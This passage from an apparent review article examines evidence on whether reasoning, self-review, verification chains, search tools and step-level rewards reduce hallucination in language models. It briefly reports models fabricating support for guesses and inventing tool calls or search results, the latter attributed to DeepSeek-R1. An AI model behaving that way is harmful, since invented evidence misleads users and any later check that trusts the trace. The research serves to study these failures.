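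The judge may also have overcounted incorrect facts. It was instructed to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no supporting evidence, so some claims whose truth was unknown would count as false. The team checked 20 of its labels by hand and agreed with all of them, but a judge that is right only 83% of the time could pass that check.

### Which facts can thinking recover?

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts that a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot retrieve. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club).

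To test storage, they showed the model the part of the article that leads up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. The fact counted as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To count as known, the fact had to pass the same threshold on four ordinary questions asked without the article. Two asked where Oasis played first, and two asked which band played first at the Boardwalk.

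By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The strongest models failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without thinking, but 11% to 12% with thinking. Among models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points on facts from the least-visited pages and 11.3 on facts from the most-visited pages.

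Some of the recovered facts would probably pass on a second try without thinking, because they fell just short of the threshold the first time. The contrast between stored and unstored facts is still large, and it fits the finding that related facts can help a model reach an answer. It also doesn't conflict with Kalai and colleagues' account of rare birthdays, because Wikipedia is a common source of training text.

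Calderon and colleagues excluded refusals from their accuracy calculation, so they did not measure whether thinking made the models more willing to guess. Refusals and other answers they could not grade were rare in their data.

### Right answers that thinking overturns

An average gain can hide questions on which thinking does harm. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, ran Qwen3 models on the same questions with and without thinking and counted the changes in both directions. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

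| Questions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.7% | 7.5% | 14% |
| NQ_Open (web searches) | 9.4% | 8.1% | 21% |
| PopQA (people, places and works) | 7.1% | 4.6% | 21% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 6.0% | 0.9% | 1% |

The two middle columns are shares of all questions. The last column is the share of the model's correct direct answers that became wrong with thinking. This share was between one in seven and one in five on factual questions, but one in a hundred on maths. On one factual question, the model answered directly that Australia administers Christmas Island, but with thinking it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

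The team calls these losses "thinking-induced hallucination", but they did not report how many answers change when the model runs twice in the same mode. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in either mode, and tries it once in each, its answer will go from right to wrong 25% of the time by chance. They also counted "I don't know" as wrong, so some losses may be abstentions. Chance does not easily explain why gains outnumbered losses on all four sets, but thinking could have spoiled far fewer answers than the table suggests.

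Predicting which questions a model will answer less accurately after thinking is also hard. The team trained a classifier to decide from the question whether Qwen3-8B should think. Across six sets of factual questions, the model's accuracy averaged 26.6% with the classifier and 27.6% when it always thought. Training the model on both thinking and direct answers to each question, with rewards for right answers, raised the average to 29.6%.

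### More answers or better answers?

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave models closed-book questions and counted right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. They told most of the models to answer only when sure, but left out this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because it made them decline more than 80% of the questions.

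The table compares little or no thinking with a small amount of thinking on SimpleQA. The last two columns follow from the accuracy and hallucination figures.

| Without → with thinking (%) | Right | Hallucinated | Abstained | Wrong when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 → 41 | 25 → 15 | 55 → 44 | 55 → 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 → 22 | 82 → 41 | 3 → 37 | 85 → 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 → 22 | 29 → 48 | 58 → 30 | 70 → 68 |
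| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 → 26 | 38 → 46 | 40 → 28 | 62 → 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 → 3 | 77 → 30 | 19 → 67 | 95 → 90 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 → 3 | 49 → 33 | 47 → 64 | 92 → 91 |

Only the two GPT-5 models' answers became much more reliable. Gemini's answers were wrong about as often as before, and its hallucination rate rose because it attempted many more questions. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell the most, but it recalled no more facts and mostly stopped answering. Ranking the models by hallucination rate alone would put Qwen3-8B's improvement above GPT-5's.

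The pattern was different on FRAMES, a set of questions that each require several facts. With thinking, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 10.4% to 15.4%, because it answered more of the questions. It declined 75% of them without thinking and only about 20% with thinking.

*Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models and found that they often still reasoned visibly in their answers with thinking turned off, especially on open-ended questions. When this happens, comparing results with thinking on and off will understate the effect of thinking.

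### Longer thinking budgets

Thinking for longer usually brought little improvement beyond the initial gain from turning thinking on. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models at different lengths of thinking, which they controlled by setting an effort level, setting a token budget, or adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. The accuracy of o4-mini stayed almost the same when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens.

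Hallucinations often increased when models thought longer. On SimpleQA, the rate rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, 25 for gpt-oss-20b (an open OpenAI model) and more than 15 for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5's rate went back up to about where it was with minimal thinking, but the model answered about twice as many questions correctly. The rate fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

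Most of these changes come from how often the models answer. At high effort, 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new hallucinations on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined at low effort. For Grok-3 mini, 93.1% of the hallucinations that disappeared became abstentions rather than correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes abstained at its lowest budget because it ran out of tokens before it finished thinking, so some of its hallucinations at higher budgets were on questions it had previously lacked the tokens to answer.

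Traces from gpt-oss-20b suggest how a guess can become an answer. In one, the model first wrote that a researcher had received recognition "maybe in 2005". It then referred to a CV and a list of fellows that it could not consult, and became "fairly sure" of the year, which was wrong. Wrong answers first appeared 45.7% of the way through traces at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as a sign of confirmation bias. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer typically appeared after more tokens. The model's repeated use of invented support is better evidence for their interpretation.

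Sampling several answers had a more consistent effect than thinking longer. Taking a vote among 15 answers reduced hallucinations in every model tested this way, by about 8 points for GPT-5 mini. Most of the reduction again came from abstentions, which can win a vote when the model's guesses disagree. Accuracy barely changed for most models.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what thinking can add. Let *A* be the right answer to a question with *m* equally likely answers, and let *I* measure how much information the trained model holds about *A*. Without outside sources, no amount of thinking can increase *I*, and the chance of failing to give the right answer is at least

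1 − (I + log 2)/log m.

For a birthday the model has never seen, *I* is 0 and *m* is 365, so the model fails at least 88% of the time. This bound is loose, and the true failure rate is 364 in 365. Failures include abstentions, so the proof doesn't show that hallucinations must rise. They rise only if the model answers more of the questions it has no information about.

### Comparisons between models

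Many reports that reasoning models hallucinate more are based on comparisons between different models. The best known is OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, a safety report from April 2025. It includes results on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people. Willison (2025) reprinted those results on a technology blog. The last two rows below are based on the assumption that both published rates are shares of all questions.

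| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither right nor hallucinated | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong when it answered | 25% | 36% | 57% |

On that assumption, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 partly because it answered far more questions and partly because its answers were less reliable. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. The results show that a newer reasoning model can be right more often than an older one and also hallucinate more often, but they can't show the effect of thinking because all three models think before answering.

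Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with related models that do not reason at length. They grouped the pairs by training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example traces, and reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that a program can check. These are two pairs from each group:

| Training for reasoning | Models compared | SimpleQA (% right) | TriviaQA (% right) |
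|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | GLM-4-32B and Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement only | MiMo-7B and RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | Llama-3.1-8B and R1 distilled | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B and R1 distilled | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

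All four pairs with both stages of training improved on both tests. Most results for the other pairs were worse, and average accuracy fell in every one of those pairs. In those models, the researchers found more traces that repeated the same flawed idea in new words. Models trained only with reinforcement learning also more often gave final answers that did not match their reasoning.

The compared models differed in data, developers and sometimes starting model, as well as training recipe. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 was compared with the finished DeepSeek-V3 chat model rather than the base model from which R1 was trained. Yao, Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy without separating wrong answers from abstentions, so a fall in accuracy could mean that the model declined more questions, and a rise can accompany more hallucinations, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

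Other researchers dispute the pattern for models with both stages. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More (2025)* reports sharply higher hallucination rates on three benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and HaluEval, after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long traces. In 200 HaluEval cases that its authors read, most errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, note that this increase often appeared even when fine-tuning came first, and they consider the effect of using both stages unsettled. Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on the wider question. Among 58 sources, they found no matched comparison in which one change improved reasoning but made facts less reliable.

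### What decides the direction?

The case that thinking longer reduces hallucination is strongest for facts a model has stored but cannot easily retrieve. Comparisons within one model support this, and the filler and recalled-facts experiments both suggest a plausible mechanism. The case that thinking longer increases hallucination is strongest when the model lacks the answer and would otherwise decline, because a longer trace gives it more chances to settle on a guess.

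In their survey of trustworthiness, Wang, Yu and colleagues describe two studies in which reasoning models were worse than other models at recognising and declining unanswerable questions. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models at the limits of their knowledge, also found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models. But in the same benchmark, gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort, so longer thinking alone does not explain the difference.

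The kind of question matters even when the prompt contains all the evidence. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in controlled settings where the right answers were known. Some questions were about details the models could read directly from the prompt, and others were about what would happen next.

| Hallucination rate, without → with thinking | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
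| Details in the context | 2.8% → 1.1% | 3.7% → 1.7% |
| What would happen next | 19.7% → 24.0% | 20.1% → 25.2% |

The researchers suggest that a long trace helps a model read carefully, but also gives it room to invent intermediate events when it has to imagine what follows. They did not test that explanation separately. Willingness to answer explains only part of the result, because thinking made almost no difference on the benchmark's questions about uncertainty.

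Greater confidence can be useful when it comes with better checking. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), Qwen3 models looked for hallucinations in text they had not written. With thinking on, they found more of the fabricated ones and answered "uncertain" less often. On closed-book questions, however, a model that is less willing to say it is uncertain may give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have abstained.

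Longer output also gives a model more chances to make a false step. A trace with ten recalled facts may lead to the right answer more often than a trace with none, and still be more likely to contain an error. Thinking could therefore lower the final-answer error rate while raising the trace error rate. Gekhman and colleagues' data make this plausible, but they had no written steps to audit with thinking off, so they could not compare trace error rates with and without thinking.

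In models from late 2026, accuracy differs only slightly between the highest effort settings. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, found that Claude Fable 5.2 answered 77% of factual questions correctly at high effort, 78% at the next level and 79% at maximum. On an earlier version of the same test, which also penalised hallucinations, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level. All these settings already allow a lot of thinking, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of turning it off.

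Extra thinking helps more clearly when the model can use it to find evidence. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 hard research questions, with and without a search tool. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered hallucinations from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged, and hallucinations rose by more than ten percentage points.

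## How much does checking each step while answering help?

Some checks depend more than others on the model that wrote the step. If a model gives the date of an event as 1850 and then reviews that answer, it relies on the same memory that produced the date. It may do better answering a new question about the date without seeing its earlier answer. A search brings in outside text, but the model still has to choose the query and read the result correctly.

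### Asking the model to review its answer

Early papers reported that models could improve their answers by criticising them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains depended on the answer key. The model was given three prompts in turn: to answer the question, to review its answer, and to answer again using the review. In one version, the process stopped as soon as the answer matched the key. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

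| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Reviews stopped by the key | One review, no key | Two reviews, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA (closed-book) | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

The answer key reveals a lot on multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a program that guessed twice among the remaining four would fix half of the wrong answers. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with reviews.

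Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. Llama-2-70B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one review with a prompt that asked for "any serious problems". A more neutral prompt, which asked the model to verify and explain its answer, lowered accuracy only to 58.0%, so some of the larger drop came from asking the model to find fault. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 88% and 91% under every review prompt, compared with 91.5% for its first answers. With only 200 questions, that difference could be due to chance.

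Other reported gains came from a weak first prompt. When the task was to write text covering a given set of concepts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated GSM8K problems for two rounds, criticizing each other's answers. This took nine responses per problem and was 83.0% accurate. A majority vote among nine independent responses was 88.2% accurate.

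### Finding an error and fixing it

A review can fail because the model doesn't notice an error or because it can't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested finding and fixing errors separately. They collected reasoning traces that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written for five tasks, including sorting words, tracking objects that people swap and completing sequences of brackets. For four of the tasks, people marked the first wrong step in the traces and agreed almost perfectly. For the bracket task, a program marked most of the traces.

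The labels also show that right answers often came from faulty traces. For logical deduction puzzles, 45 of the 300 sampled traces had right answers, but the annotators found a mistake in 294 of the 300, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers (87%) had a faulty trace. For the bracket task, the rate was at least 30%. Both rates are far above the 4% that Wei and colleagues counted in maths. In one word-sorting trace, PaLM 2 dropped "hypochlorite" from the list in its fourth step but put it back in the right place in the answer.

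Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9%. The researchers also used these verdicts to predict whether the final answer was wrong, but many of the results were worse than calling every answer wrong.

One experiment tested whether PaLM 2 could repair a mistake when given its true location. The model kept the steps before the mistake, rewrote the faulty step and continued from there. A control experiment repeated this with a randomly chosen step.

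| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |

Giving the model the location of the mistake clearly helped, but on most tasks a random location produced about half the gain, probably because any retry gives the model another chance. Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. Giving the true location also reveals that there is a mistake, which the model would not normally know.

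The last column includes only right answers whose traces contained a mistake, because the procedure didn't change traces without one. Repairing a false step can therefore make an answer wrong when it had been right by luck. If the rates for tracking objects held generally, repair would lower the accuracy of any model that got more than about 87% of those questions right. This threshold is rough because the loss rate for that task is based on only three traces.

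More recent work tests whether models can find an error when they don't have to solve the problem themselves. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave six models a student's faulty solution together with the correct one, and they still had trouble locating the error. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in maths, was among the weaker ones. The researchers also had the models first write a corrected version of the student's own solution, so that the models could compare two texts that followed the same method.

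The size of the drops from 2023 does not carry over to models with a thinking mode, which often revisit their steps without being prompted. But their self-checks can still go wrong, as when reflection strengthened false claims about internet protocols.

### Hiding the draft

A model can check a claim without new information but also without seeing what it wrote before. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) built a method around this idea in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. It has four steps, shown here with the magazine question:

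1. The model drafts an answer: *Arthur's Magazine* started in 1850 and *First for Women* in 1989, so *Arthur's Magazine* came first.
2. It reads the draft and plans questions that would test it, such as "When did *Arthur's Magazine* start?"
3. It answers those questions.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a revised version.

The versions of the method differ mainly in the third step. In the joint version, the model plans and answers the questions in one prompt that also contains the draft. In the two-step version, the model answers them in a second prompt without the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, so the model cannot see the draft or its other answers. Another variant, "factor and revise", adds a prompt in which the model explicitly checks for disagreements between the draft and the new answers.

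The team tested Llama 65B on requests for lists, such as politicians born in a certain city, and on short biographies.

| | Right names per list | Wrong names per list | Share of names right | Biography facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% | – |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% | 63.7% |
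| Factor and revise | – | – | – | 71.4% |

On lists, both versions that hid the draft beat the joint version, and separating the questions from each other brought no further gain. The method improved the lists mostly by deleting names. The two-step version removed 77% of the wrong names, but also about a third of the right ones.

Hiding the draft matters because having "1850" in the prompt makes the model more likely to answer 1850 when asked for the date. In the snowballing experiments, GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when given them in a new session. Asking the question separately also removes the surrounding argument, which may have interfered with recall.

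But a model can repeat an error even when the error is not in its prompt. Tyen and colleagues had PaLM 2 rewrite a faulty step from a prompt that ended just before it, and the model often wrote the same step again. They had to allow up to eight attempts to get a different one. If a model has learned that the magazine started in 1850, Chain-of-Verification will confirm that date. If it has learned no date, its new answer is another guess, though a disagreement between the two guesses is at least a sign that the date may be wrong.

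### Checking a draft with a tool

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) adds a search engine to the checking step. The model first writes a chain-of-thought answer. It then assesses whether the answer is plausible and true, writes search queries, and receives up to 400 characters from the top web page for each query. It uses this evidence to write a critique and a corrected answer. The cycle runs up to three times and stops early if the answer no longer changes.

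The control condition kept the prompts but removed the search engine, so the model had to write the evidence itself. This separates the effect of outside information from the effect of rechecking. The table gives exact-match accuracy for the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT on 500 questions from each dataset. AmbigNQ contains web queries with several accepted answers.

| Accuracy (%) | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
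|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (the draft) | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Self-consistency, 10 samples | 52.6 | 75.4 | 35.8 |
| Check with evidence the model wrote | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| Check with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |

Search clearly helped on AmbigNQ and HotpotQA. On TriviaQA, which ChatGPT already answered well, a simple vote did as well as the check with search. The made-up evidence helped ChatGPT slightly, but on AmbigNQ it lowered the accuracy of an older model, text-davinci-003, from 44.2% to 42.0%.

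For maths, the model wrote a Python program, and an interpreter returned either its result or an error message. The tool added much less here. ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter and to 77.0% without it. On problems about tables, it rose from 75.0% to 89.0% with the interpreter and to 87.0% without it. Most of ChatGPT's gain therefore came from rereading the program, although text-davinci-003's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 1.8 points when it reread its programs without the interpreter.

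One likely reason is that an interpreter can detect errors such as a missing variable, but a program that runs without errors may still solve the wrong problem. A calculator would likewise confirm only that 1850 comes before 1989. Test suites can also miss mistakes. Yu and colleagues cite EvalPlus, a stricter set of programming tests that rejected programs weaker tests had accepted.

### Newer models with and without web search

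The benchmark *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) is the closest modern counterpart to the ReAct comparison. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another language model asked two follow-up questions after each. Except in programming, the tested model had to cite a source for its factual claims. A model judge then looked up the source, reading the full text where it could, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support it.

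For programming, the judge looked for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist, and counted the whole response as hallucinated if it found one.

| Hallucination rate (%) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, thinking | GPT-5.2, thinking and search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 46.4 | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 79.4 | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
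| Medicine | 72.7 | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 36.8 | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 58.8 | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by 29%. For GPT-5.2, thinking helped most with law, while search helped far more than thinking in the other three fields. The rate was slightly higher with search for GPT-5.2 on law and Claude on programming, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

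On research questions, Fan and colleagues separated claims with an invented or wrong reference from claims that the cited source did not support.

| Research questions (%) | Reference failed | Content unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking and search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

With search, the models rarely cited papers that did not exist, but they still often cited real papers for claims those papers did not support. For example, one model claimed that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the cited paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so the models may have filled in details from the title and abstract. Claude's lower rate may partly reflect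 its choice of sources, since it cited more encyclopedias while GPT-5.2 found more research papers.

These rates are much higher than ReAct's, which was about 1.6% of all answers, but the two are not directly comparable. *HalluHard* counts claims rather than short answers in three of its four fields, concentrates on obscure details, and marks a true claim as hallucinated if its source does not support it. The models could also choose when to search, so the results measure the effect of having access to search, not of checking every claim. They show that lookups still greatly reduce hallucination in models from late 2025, though they fall far short of the near-elimination that the 2022 labels suggest.

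With search, models make few errors on easier questions. Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and web search. GPT-5 got 41% in the closed-book test by Zhao and colleagues, where it often declined to answer. Even without search, GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, a benchmark of long answers about well-documented topics.

Google's FACTS benchmark has a closed-book part, which forbids search, and a part that allows it. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on the closed-book part and 73.2% on the search part. GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The two parts use different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores does not measure how much search helped it. But Gemini's lead over Claude was 46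 points on the closed-book part and only 11 on the search part, which is consistent with search partly making up for what a model does not remember.

### Errors that tools add

An outside check can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Gou and colleagues also ran *CRITIC* in a version that corrected only wrong answers, using the answer key to pick them. Comparing it with the ordinary version gives an estimate of how many answers the check repaired and how many it spoiled:

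| ChatGPT (% of questions) | Draft right | Repaired | Spoiled | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 62.0 |
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 75.1 |
| HotpotQA | 32.7 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 40.3 |

On AmbigNQ, the check made some correct answers wrong, and their number equaled about 15% of the correct drafts. On TriviaQA, such errors cancelled most of the gain from the check's corrections. The counts of these errors may include a few answers that the check had corrected in an earlier round. A search may return a page about a different person with the same name, or an extract too short to settle the question, and the model may then follow the page instead of its own correct answer.

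ReAct prompts caused a larger loss on the same questions. Using Gou and colleagues' version of ReAct, which had their own search tool, ChatGPT scored 63.7% on TriviaQA, nine points below plain chain of thought. Checking the ReAct answers with *CRITIC* raised the score to 75.5%. Retrieved text can therefore mislead a model that would have answered correctly from memory, and a later check can correct many of these errors.

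Models can also fail to use a tool when they need it. In clinical tests that Yu and colleagues review, models sometimes reached a diagnosis through seemingly coherent reasoning without asking for the decisive evidence. Models may instead call a tool that doesn't exist or make up its result, as DeepSeek-R1 did in tests by Zhou, Tie and colleagues. An invented search result is especially harmful because it looks like outside evidence to the model, to readers and to any later check that treats the trace as accurate.

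False alarms matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false, and a checker catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it would flag 45 false ones and 95 true ones, so about two thirds of its warnings would be wrong. If the model deleted every flagged claim, it would remove more than two true claims for each false one.

### After every step or once at the end

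Chain-of-Verification and CRITIC check a finished draft. A check can also run after each step, before the model uses that step. If a search immediately corrects a date from 1850 to 1844, no later sentence can depend on the wrong date, so the model doesn't have to find those sentences at the end.

*HalluHard* found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response appeared again later in the same conversation. A check after the first response could have stopped these repeats. In programming, however, the hallucination rate fell as the conversation went on, apparently because the questions became narrower.

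A final check may still be enough to block a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues describe a trace in which a model had to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. The model gave the remainder of 1024 as 29, although it is 1, got three more remainders wrong, multiplied them and answered 27. Anyone with a calculator can find the correct answer, 3, without seeing the model's steps. Checking the first remainder would also have shown where the reasoning went wrong and saved the later work.

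Tyen and colleagues compared the two kinds of check on finished traces. In one condition, the model read the whole trace and named the first mistake. In another, it judged each step after reading the trace up to that point, as it would if it were checking while writing. In a third, it wrote out its reasoning before judging each step.

| Correct verdicts over the five tasks (%) | Whole trace | Each step | Each step, with reasoning |
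|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39.8 | 52.9 | 43.4 |
| PaLM 2 | 17.1 | 23.7 | 24.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.4 | 14.8 | 14.3 |

Checking each step located more mistakes, but it also raised more false alarms on sound traces. The researchers suspect that every additional judgement gives the model another chance to see a mistake that isn't there. With a false alarm rate of 5% per judgement, a single check would pass 95% of sound traces, while ten checks would pass only 60%. Most test traces contained a mistake, which favours a checker that flags mistakes readily. On the traces of a model that is usually right, checking each step could do worse overall.

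Writing out the reasoning before each verdict had no consistent effect. It raised GPT-4's score from 65.3% to 90.7% on tracking objects, but lowered its score from 67.7% to 10.3% on logical deduction.

Checking each step also takes more computation. Checking a ten-step trace once means reading ten steps, but checking after every step and rereading the trace so far each time means reading 55. Storing the processed text avoids some of this repetition, but the model still has to produce ten verdicts. Checking against sources also requires searching and reading. The judge in *HalluHard* may run up to five rounds of search for one claim, and each round can involve opening two web pages and a PDF. For about 120 claims, the searches cost 11 cents, not including the cost of the model's reading. Two postgraduates needed around ten hours to extract and check a similar number of claims by hand.

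A system can save money by searching only where a cheaper check suggests it may be wrong. The ReAct study's second hybrid did this by searching only after a split vote. However, this approach leaves errors unchecked when the system is confident in them.

None of these experiments compares checking after every step with a single final check on the same budget. Tyen and colleagues gave the step-by-step checks far more computation, and they measured whether the model found the mistake, not whether it then answered correctly. The *CRITIC* study compared ReAct, which looks things up during reasoning, with a check after the draft, and the later check did better on all three question sets with ChatGPT. But the two methods used different numbers of searches, and ReAct used its lookups to gather facts as well as to test them. Yu and colleagues call for comparisons with the same evidence and the same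 budget. One such test would give a model ten searches per question, either spread over the steps or saved for the finished draft, and then count wrong answers, false steps and right answers that checking turned wrong.

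## What changes when models are trained with feedback on each step?

Checking a model's steps as it answers takes extra computation for every question. Developers can instead give feedback on each step during training, hoping the model will then write fewer false steps when nothing checks them.

Outcome-based feedback scores only the final answer, while process-based feedback scores each step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* writes the quantity that training tries to maximise as

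- outcome-based: E[R(x, y)]
- process-based: E[R_1 + R_2 + … + R_K]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the complete response and *R* is its score. *R_k* is the score of step *k*, given everything written up to that point, and E is the average over the responses the model writes.

Suppose a model in training writes four traces for the magazine question, and each trace is rewarded only for its final answer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, calculates each trace's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the trace's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

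| Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 and 1989, compared correctly | Right | 1 | +1 |
| 1850 and 1989, compared correctly | Right | 1 | +1 |
| 1844 and 1989, compared wrongly | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| 1994 and 1989, compared correctly | Wrong | 0 | −1 |

GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in the trace, so it makes the false date 1850 more likely and the true date 1844 less likely in the trace that went wrong only at the end. Over many questions this partly evens out, because false steps lead to wrong answers more often than true ones do. Scoring each step would immediately make the true date more likely and the false date less likely.

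### Grade-school maths with human labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. In the outcome-based version, the model saw five worked examples and wrote 96 traces for each training problem. The researchers trained it on the traces that reached the right answer, then repeated the cycle. In the process-based version, the model learned to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions. The outcome-based version needed far less human writing, because a final answer takes one to four tokens and a full solution takes hundreds.

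The team also trained reward models, which learn to score reasoning traces. The outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the trace would end in the right answer. The process reward model learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct, using 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. At test time, each system generated 96 traces per problem and selected one by majority vote or with a reward model. Two raters then looked for wrong steps in 200 traces with right answers from each of ten systems.

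| Trained on | Answer picked by | Trace error (range) | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
| Human solutions | Vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Vote | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) | 20.2% |
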